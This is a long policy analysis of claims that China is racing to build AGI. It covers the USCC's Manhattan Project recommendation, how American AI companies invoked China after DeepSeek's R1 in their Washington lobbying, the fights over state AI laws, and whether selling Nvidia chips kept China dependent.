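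Hsu's account is second-hand and covers one person's conversations, but it deserves some weight because he had often warned about China's technological strength and had no obvious reason to play it down. The commission's own fact-finding trips abroad that year were to Taiwan and Japan. Hsu also thought Chinese science was cautious about new ideas but excellent at large projects once the government set a clear goal. If so, the absence of a race in 2024 did not mean that China would be slow to start one.

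Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. Beijing would see that AGI was possible and start its own emergency programme. The United States could sabotage that programme, bomb it, sell China access to American AGI, or enjoy a year of fast growth and then face a rival with the same technology. Gwern doubted that supporters of a race had chosen among these options, and thought a lead was hardly worth the danger of getting it if nobody was willing to use it. This argument concerns how much racing alone is worth in the payoff tables, so it matters even to someone who is certain that China is racing.

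Gwern compared this to the original Manhattan Project, whose leaders had set out to beat Hitler to the bomb. Gwern thought they should have asked what the bomb was for once it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Much of the commission's reasoning had appeared in June 2024 in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that a lead of only months might be enough, and that the United States had to get it first. Kuiken did not credit Aschenbrenner when explaining the proposal to Axios, so any direct influence is a guess based on the timing and the similar arguments.

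Aschenbrenner made more careful claims about China than Helberg did. He wrote that American companies were well ahead because they had made a much bigger bet on AI than any Chinese effort had. He warned about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI".

He thought China could then catch up in two ways. The first was to build more chips and power plants. Chinese factories had shown they could make chips with the same generation of manufacturing technology as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse in performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. The largest future data centres would need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and in a decade China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the United States' entire capacity. The second way was to steal American algorithms or finished models.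 Aschenbrenner thought better algorithms might soon be worth as much to American laboratories as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger, but that the laboratories' security was too poor to stop Chinese spies.

Aschenbrenner was describing what China could do if it decided to make an all-out effort to build AGI, and he did not think it had decided to. He wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP." But he expected growing AI revenues and the automation of programming to get the party's attention, and concluded that Americans should "operate under the assumption" that they would face such an effort.

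### From a forecast to a fact

Aschenbrenner said that China would probably race one day and that Americans should plan for it. Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China might be further ahead than they knew. Helberg told Reuters that China was racing. Planning for an uncertain event is often sensible, but if someone repeats a planning assumption without the word "assume", listeners will take it for an observed fact. Helberg may have had other grounds for his statement, but he did not respond to Lovely's request for comment.

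News coverage can add to the confusion between AI and AGI. The commission wrote that leadership in AI could reshape the global balance of power. In a summary for the trade publication MeriTalk, Burgan wrote that Chinese investment in AI had raised concerns about AGI tilting that balance. Readers could easily conclude that the commission had found that China was investing in AGI.

"China is racing" and "China may start racing" call for different policies, because an American Manhattan Project might provoke China to start but can do little to provoke it if it is already racing. Supporters of the programme could reply that the distinction hardly matters, because building AGI would take years and China might start at any time. If, for illustration, the chance of China starting is 20 per cent in each year, the chance that it will have started within three years is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about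 49 per cent, even if it is doing nothing today. A government could reasonably prepare for that. But an American project would be hard to hide and might itself convince Beijing that AGI was worth racing for. If it raised the yearly chance to 40 per cent, the chance over three years would be about 78 per cent.

The two claims also suggest different first steps. If the main danger is that China will recognise the importance of AGI and steal American work, the most urgent task is to protect the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner argued. Better security would be useful whatever Beijing intended, and would be unlikely to provoke anyone. The commission's two specific measures for the AGI programme were both meant to make American development larger and faster, and neither dealt with security.

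Aschenbrenner had an answer to Gwern's question about the purpose of winning. He thought a two-year lead would let the United States pause for perhaps six months to make its systems safe, and then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI in return for not building dangerous versions. He expected it to rush if its lead were only two months. His plan depends on the leader actually taking that pause, which the commission's recommendation did not provide for.

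### After the recommendation

When Axios spoke to the commissioners in early 2025, they were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, and Congress was mostly occupied with a budget bill. Later federal support for AI is hard to credit to the recommendation, because others already wanted much of what it proposed. The White House had met AI and data centre companies in September 2024 to discuss building data centres faster and finding power for them. OpenAI had called for more government funding the week before the report appeared. Helberg's own example of government action was faster permits for data centres, which their owners would want whatever China was doing.

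A DX rating for AI equipment, or multiyear federal contracts with AGI as their stated purpose, would be a clearer sign of the commission's influence, because those were the distinctive parts of its proposal. Neither would show by itself whether the officials responsible had relied on the commission's advice, or whether they had believed Helberg's claim about China or Kuiken's argument for acting without such a claim.

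A member of the commission's own staff later described China's strategy in terms that fit poorly with a race to AGI. Luong, whose testimony the commission had cited in 2024, had joined its staff by March 2026, when she published *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on Chinese AI. She wrote that China was pursuing leadership "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". In the first loop, Chinese companies release cheap, open models, many people use and adapt them, and the companies learn from the results. In the second, factories and robots that run on AI produce data about the physical world, which developers use to improve the next models. She left open whether China preferred this strategy or had been forced into it by a shortage of chips.

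If Luong is right, the United States could win a race to build the most capable model and still fall behind in industrial AI. A system that met the commission's full definition of AGI might prevent that, since it would outperform the best human engineers, but a programme that produced anything less would not.

In April 2026, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan directly contradicted Helberg's statement in testimony to a House committee. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". This was a little too strong, since the five-year plan approved the month before had arguably called for research towards AGI.

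The commission's public priorities had also shifted by 2026. In July, Kuiken, now its vice chair, led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he had requested. In August he told Reuters, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation". He was discussing a new paper on Chinese data policy and may have meant only the proposals in it. The technology chapters of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, were about China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models.

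Two House committee chairmen feared a different kind of defeat. In a joint report that month, they warned that American businesses were coming to depend on cheap Chinese models that anyone can download (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). Their first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative that could compete with those models on price and performance.

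## What American AI companies told Washington about China

Within ten days of DeepSeek releasing R1 on 20 January 2025, Americans were using it to argue for contradictory policies. Some said the model showed that chip controls had failed. The head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said controls now mattered more than ever. Others said the country could no longer risk much AI regulation. Over the next two years, the leading companies took versions of these arguments to Washington, and each stood to gain from the policy it recommended.

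### Three lessons from one model

R1 alarmed investors because it seemed so cheap. DeepSeek made it by further training a general model, V3, to reason through problems by rewarding correct answers. It reported that V3 had cost about $5.5 million to train. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Meyer (2025) then reported in Fortune that American shares lost more than $1 trillion on 27 January, and that President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries".

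The $5.5 million was a marginal cost. Lawfare noted that it excluded the cost of the chips, the data centre and the technical staff. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even this low figure was roughly what one should have expected. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out about a year after the American models it was compared with, and he thought it was weaker by an amount equivalent to roughly halving the training cost. It should therefore have cost about an eighth as much, or $5 million if an American model had cost $40 million. Amodei was judging a competitor, but he concluded only that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

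People who thought the controls had failed could point out that DeepSeek had built R1, a leading model, while they were in force. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) added that the controls might be speeding China up, because its engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips. But DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1 was good evidence against the 2022 rule but weak evidence about the rules that replaced it. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month of issuing the 2022 rule but took almost another year to correct it. A quicker correction might have left DeepSeek with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing performance.

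Amodei had been calling for tighter controls for several weeks before R1 appeared. He argued that cheaper training made the controls more important, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. He expected "AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which American companies would have. He thought that if China had them too, it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and perhaps take a commanding lead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI would help build better AI. He wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

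All of this required the controls to hold and chips to remain the main constraint, but it did not require a belief about what Beijing was planning. R1 was poor evidence on both requirements. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. If he was right, the controls had not held DeepSeek back much, and scarcity had not forced it to innovate, contrary to what Brookings suggested.

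The lesson about regulation had the least support. Thierer (2025), a policy analyst who favours light regulation, told a House committee that R1 was the AI Sputnik moment he had feared. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, was sceptical of calls to weaken regulation in response, according to NYU Stern's *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025). American safety law can hardly have helped DeepSeek catch up, because there was almost none for frontier models. California's governor had vetoed the main bill, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out. China, by contrast, required DeepSeek to test a chatbot before offering it to the public.

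One reading of R1 did come close to the race claim. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced strong models just before the Lunar New Year, and called the timing "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government". The timing alone is weak evidence of government coordination, because rival companies have their own reasons to announce models before a long national holiday.

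### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 8,700 replies, according to TechTarget. Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", so companies had a good idea which arguments the White House would welcome.

OpenAI (2025) relied on arguments about China more than the other companies did. It wrote in its opening paragraph that American companies were approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the State Council's 2017 plan, which did not name AGI as a goal. A reader who didn't know the plan could easily conclude that Beijing had set a deadline for reaching AGI. OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving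 a source.

OpenAI used China to support nearly everything it wanted, most strikingly on copyright. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and publishers were suing OpenAI over whether training a model qualified. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, so if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If they lost in court, American companies would have to pay for licences or use less data, and they had a great deal of money. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated about half a million books, and it remained a leading developer. The same argument could also be made against almost any law that American companies obey and Chinese companies do not.

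OpenAI counted 781 proposed state bills and suggested that companies that voluntarily let the federal government test their models should be protected from state rules on frontier models. It named California's SB 1047 as an example of the rules it wanted to avoid. It also asked for "rated orders" to speed up deliveries of turbines and transformers for data centres. Four months earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had wanted a similar priority for the AGI programme it proposed.

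Anthropic (2025) wrote more about what powerful AI could do than about what China wanted. It expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious, though it did not consider R1 dangerous to national security. It asked the government to ban H20 sales to China, to require anti-smuggling agreements from some countries, and to lower the limit on chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

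Meta argued that open models, which anyone can download, are "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. It warned that restricting them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer replied that researchers had already used Meta's open model, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta also wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

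The fourth submission, Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), hardly mentioned China.

| Company | What it said about China | What it asked for | How this served its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The party is determined to overtake America by 2030 | Fair use, override of state laws, faster power projects, freer chip exports to friendly countries, bans on Huawei chips | Cheaper data, less liability, more foreign customers, weaker Chinese rivals |
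| Anthropic | China is developing powerful AI with military uses | Tighter chip controls, federal testing of models, 50 gigawatts of power | Chinese rivals would have fewer chips, and Anthropic already tested its models |
| Google | More American patents are going to Chinese owners | Fair use, override of state laws, new power lines, looser export rules | Cheaper data, less liability, easier foreign sales of cloud computing |
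| Meta | Chinese models will set the standard if America restricts open ones | No limits on open models, a fair-use order, relief from differing state rules | It could keep releasing Llama freely and face fewer lawsuits |

In its submission, Google asked for much the same things as OpenAI on copyright, state laws and energy, but it wrote about innovation and an unspecified "global AI competition". It named China in only one passage, a complaint about patents. The requests therefore did not depend on the China argument, although that argument may have made them more persuasive.

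The individual letters also give an incomplete picture of what the companies told Washington. Anthropic did not ask for fair use in its letter, but it belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI. The coalition sent the White House separate comments defending existing copyright law.

The companies got part of what they wanted. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations, such as faster permits for data centres, reflected its submission. The White House also endorsed open models. But Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan did not address copyright, although some developers had asked for this. Trump made their argument at the launch, saying that nobody could build a successful AI programme while paying for every book and article, and that China was not paying for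 them.

A couple of months later, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the plainest version of the race claim from any of these companies. In an interview for Axios' *Inside the AI race*, which Meta sponsored, he said that the Chinese were "all in on AI and super intelligence" and would invest a trillion dollars by 2030. Alibaba's chief executive had by then named superintelligence as his company's final aim, but the Chinese government had not adopted that aim. The government's 2017 plan does set a target of 1 trillion for 2030, but the target is in yuan, worth about a seventh as much as dollars, and it measures the size of the AI industry, not investment.

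### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia drew the opposite lesson about chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls "a failure". He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since the start of Biden's presidency (Vaid, 2025, *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*). On an earnings call a week later, he said American policy assumed that China could not make AI chips, an assumption he called "clearly wrong". Nvidia had just written off $5.5 billion because it could no longer sell its H20 chip in China.

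Huang's claim was about China's abilities and how its companies would respond, so he could make it without knowing anything about Beijing's plans for AGI. His market figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a company barred from selling its best products in a country will lose share there even if the local substitutes are poor. Better support came from Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who told Xi in February 2025 that his worries about the controls had eased, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He said a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards making China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in chips by 2028, though he had his own reasons to sound confident in front of Xi. Anthropic has since cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at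 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China can make AI chips, as Huang said, but on those figures it makes too few to replace Nvidia's.

The two companies also argued in public about smuggling. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in false baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Anthropic's larger point, that chips were being smuggled to China, later gained support when federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there.

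### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made its fullest case in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States tightens its controls and has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does not tighten them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic's premises about Beijing are that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, is preparing its army for wars fought with AI, and already uses AI for censorship and repression. Public evidence supports all of these to some degree, and none of them is a claim that Beijing has a project to build AGI. Anthropic even treats the AI+ initiative as part of the threat. In its second scenario, China gains an advantage with slightly worse models because its companies, officials and army adopt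 them faster. Someone who thinks Beijing cares only about adoption could therefore accept most of Anthropic's case.

Anthropic also rejects the usual picture of a race. It writes that the term can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and it expects a continuing contest for advantage instead. This is closer to Colin Kahl's view than to Aschenbrenner's. Yet Anthropic also describes 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" and wants to "lock in" a lead. These positions are compatible because it expects recursive self-improvement to move whoever has more compute further ahead. This is a weaker form of the belief in a decisive strategic advantage, in which the leader does not win outright but becomes very hard to catch.

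Anthropic does not give enough support for the figure of 12 to 24 months. The estimates it cites put American models at least several months ahead. It argues that Chinese laboratories stay that close by using two workarounds, and that closing both would turn America's advantage in compute into a larger lead. One study it cites puts that advantage at about 11 to 1 if the government strengthens the controls. But RAND had already put it at roughly 10 to 1 in 2025, when Chinese models were catching up, so the ratio alone does not produce a long lead. The size of the lead depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from the workarounds, which Anthropic does not calculate.

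The first workaround is access to American chips. Anthropic cites smuggling, as well as a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close this gap in the export controls, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

The second is distillation, in which a laboratory sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so that it acquires some of the rival model's abilities. The accusation goes back to R1. David Sacks said in January 2025 that there was evidence DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with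 Claude, a figure that SolaScript's *2028* (2026) repeats.

Those numbers are good evidence that the practice was organised and large. They don't measure how much it improved the Chinese models, which is what matters for the 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. A stronger test would be whether the gap widens after American companies block the accounts. Without waiting for such a test, the White House published a memo on the subject and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill.

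ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is the most detailed reply. It was written by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread through economies and armies. Ding notes that Amodei's forecast had moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, and jokes that AGI is always two years away. The joke is a little unfair, because a delay of a year or so is small for a forecast of this kind, and by April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself.

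Ding's stronger objection is about the speed of adoption. Anthropic says an army could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies of comparable breadth, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity mattered to armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If the military effects of AI are ten years away, a two-year lead in 2028 matters much less, and the risk that controls help China build its own chip industry matters much more. Ding acknowledges that self-improving AI could spread faster than electricity did, but he gives the possibility little space, as one of his readers complained.

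He also rejects the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI world. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model made by Moonshot in Beijing. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* had similarly criticized Amodei's 2025 essay for presenting a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by China.

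Anthropic's most important argument for domestic policy is about safety. It says that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments become reluctant to regulate, so a large lead would leave room for caution. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Ding answers that a large lead does not necessarily make AI safer and that tighter controls make cooperation with China harder. A lead over China would also not reduce the rivalry among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which release competing models whatever Chinese companies do. The extra time would improve safety only if American companies agreed to use it for that purpose or a government made them. Amodei took up this problem in an essay in September 2026.

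### SB 1047 and the attempt to override the states

The China argument had its first big test in California. Under SB 1047, a company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, and both houses approved the final version in August by about three to one. Opponents warned that the bill would help China. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead, because of their importance to national security. Anthropic, after winning several amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

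Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He may have had other reasons, such as the industry's importance to California, but his explanation did not mention China. A year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, even though the China argument had become much more common in Washington by then. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

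Companies had more to gain from Congress, which could override every state at once. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban was a small part of the bill, so the vote is weak evidence of support for it. In the Senate its main supporter, Ted Cruz, argued that differing state rules would help China win. Amodei, who was as worried about China as anyone in the industry, publicly opposed the ban because it would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal, but fear of China had not been enough to save the ban.

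Supporters tried and failed to attach a measure overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order cites rivalry as a reason, saying that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It does not say that the adversaries are trying to build AGI. Three days earlier, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter (2025)*, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. That decision seems inconsistent with a belief that the race was close enough to justify overriding the states.

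An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 submission that this would take an act of Congress. OpenAI did get something like the other half of its bargain. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in August 2026 officials showed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The White House had described regulation as a handicap in the race, but Trump had ordered this form of safety testing in June because of growing risks from new models.

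### What lobbying filings show

Federal law requires companies that lobby Congress or the administration to file a report every quarter. Each report gives the company's lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the general subjects, the bills involved and the bodies its lobbyists contacted. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Both spent far less than Meta, which reported about $24 million for 2024 but lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

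These increases came before R1, so DeepSeek cannot have caused them. A more likely explanation is that legislators had begun writing bills about AI. The filings don't divide a company's total spending by subject, so they can't show how much went to export controls as opposed to copyright. They also don't record what lobbyists said about China or which side the company took, so Anthropic and Nvidia can both list export controls while asking for opposite things.

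Federal lobbying reports omit much of the activity described above. Companies disclose their lobbying on California bills to the state. Comments sent in reply to a public request, like those of March 2025, don't count as lobbying contacts, and neither does a sponsored interview. The filings help date a company's interest in a bill, but its arguments are in its letters and speeches.

### Belief and convenience

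A company can sincerely believe something that also makes it money, and its executives may find such a belief unusually easy to adopt. A request's profitability therefore does not prove that the argument for it was dishonest. Cases where acting on the belief would reduce the company's profit provide better evidence.

OpenAI's record gives some reason to suspect that it chose the China argument for its usefulness, though the people making the argument may well have believed it. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, recalls that OpenAI had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two before it asked for a voluntary system. China published its goal for 2030 in 2017, so that goal cannot explain the change. New state bills and a new president fit the timing better. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI used competition with China to argue for cheaper data,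 lighter rules and more customers, but it did not identify any burdensome duty that the same danger might impose on OpenAI.

Meta and Nvidia cited competition with China to defend products they were already selling or giving away. If Chinese military use of American technology was a serious danger, Meta had to explain why the Chinese army should be able to download Llama, and Nvidia had to explain why it should sell advanced chips in China. Both argued that the world would otherwise depend on Chinese products, a position that required neither company to give up any business.

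The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Anthropic. Amodei argued for chip controls before R1 made the subject popular, and the company opposed the ban on state laws even though the ban would have spared it some rules. In 2025 it told the White House that developers like itself should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. That September it stopped selling to companies controlled from China, which cost it some revenue. It had also asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority, which it would have had little reason to do if it feared what the agencies might find. But chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and a law against distillation would protect its main product. Ding adds that several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work at Anthropic, so the company's support for the controls is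 not an independent endorsement of them.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether the companies believed what they told Washington about China. It would suggest real belief if executives discussed a Chinese AGI programme in private planning and spent money to protect their models from Chinese spies. If China appeared mainly in drafts for legislators, the companies may have raised it because it helped their requests. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public. Without them, a company could make its claims easier to judge by saying in advance what evidence about China would lead it to withdraw a request.

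## Selling chips to keep China dependent: policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the White House accepted Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China. Officials allowed some sales partly because they believed this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and lead China to build fewer of its own. This belief is easier to test than the race claim, because Nvidia reports its sales every quarter. Its sales to China were small, largely because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

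### What the argument predicts

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument most bluntly in a CNBC interview in July 2025. He said he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and stressed that they would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. David Sacks and Jensen Huang made much the same argument in milder terms.

The dependence comes mainly from software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, and moving a model to a Huawei chip can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code. A company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch. Huawei then misses out on the income and customer complaints that would help it improve, and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply of Nvidia chips.

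If the argument is right, Chinese companies should buy the chips in large numbers, Chinese chipmakers should sell fewer than they otherwise would, and Beijing should let both happen.

Whether Chinese chipmakers lose sales to Nvidia depends on how short of chips China is. If Chinese companies want 1 million chips a year and domestic factories can make 300,000, Nvidia takes customers from Huawei only once it sells more than 700,000. Below that, the companies still need every domestic chip. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick opposing H20 sales, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that a ban was unlikely to shift demand to Chinese chips, because Chinese makers could not match Nvidia's scale.

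The example leaves out the possibility that even a modest supply of Nvidia chips would keep developers using CUDA out of habit. But it shows that sales would have to be large to hold back Chinese chipmakers, and sales that large would give China much more computing power.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule, by requiring a licence. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In explaining the policy, an official cited the belief that selling chips would keep China dependent, but the magnets and the money were reasons to allow the sales even without that belief.

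On 8 December 2025 Trump offered to let China buy the H200, this time with the US government taking 25 per cent of sales. Five months earlier, Lutnick had offered the reassurance that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, and BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* called it Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

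BIS published the formal rule on 13 January 2026. Exporters had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, and could send China no more than half the volume they sold in the United States. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips come from Taiwan, the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff when they arrived for testing.

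The rule divided Republicans. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell there freely. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, welcomed the sales as a way for America to remain "the standard, rather than the beta", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). ArcaMax reported that Sacks opposed Mast's bill to give Congress a say over chip exports.

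### What Nvidia sold

H20 sales hardly resumed. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and said the large orders it had expected never came, which it blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

The H200 also sold poorly in China at first. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Lutnick said the same in April, and Senator Chris Coons wrote to him in May asking for clearer answers. By then the department had cleared around 10 Chinese firms to buy the chip. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told the House that shipments had begun but were "very few".

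Sales then picked up. In late August, ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that over the next quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. On 17 November the company said it would stop shipping these chips to China. BIS had just published a much stricter rule on overseas data centres, so the halt is poor evidence of what Chinese buyers wanted.

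Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. If a chip costs about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would be about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number approved.

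Kessler answered national security worries by pointing to the small number of shipments, but FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026) argued that even limited sales were dangerous. Either way, Kessler's defence weakened the dependence argument, because so few sales could hardly make China dependent.

### What Beijing did

Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in July 2025, the month Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, over alleged risks that the chip could be tracked or controlled remotely. Nvidia denied building in any such feature. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

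Lutnick may have helped to defeat the strategy by announcing it. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials found his remark about addiction insulting, and that regulators then pressed companies to avoid the H20. In September regulators told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

A better chip, the H200, did not change Beijing's approach at first. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officers had told shipping agents the H200 could not enter China, and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. The same month Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, advised caution about ordering H200s and questioned America's "true strategic intent". By August Beijing was letting in small batches.

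Chinese chipmakers also had government money. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, points to the national chip fund that China launched in May 2024. By starting the fund, Beijing made clear that it did not intend to rely on Nvidia. The fund was not a reaction to the sales, since it began more than a year before Lutnick's interview.

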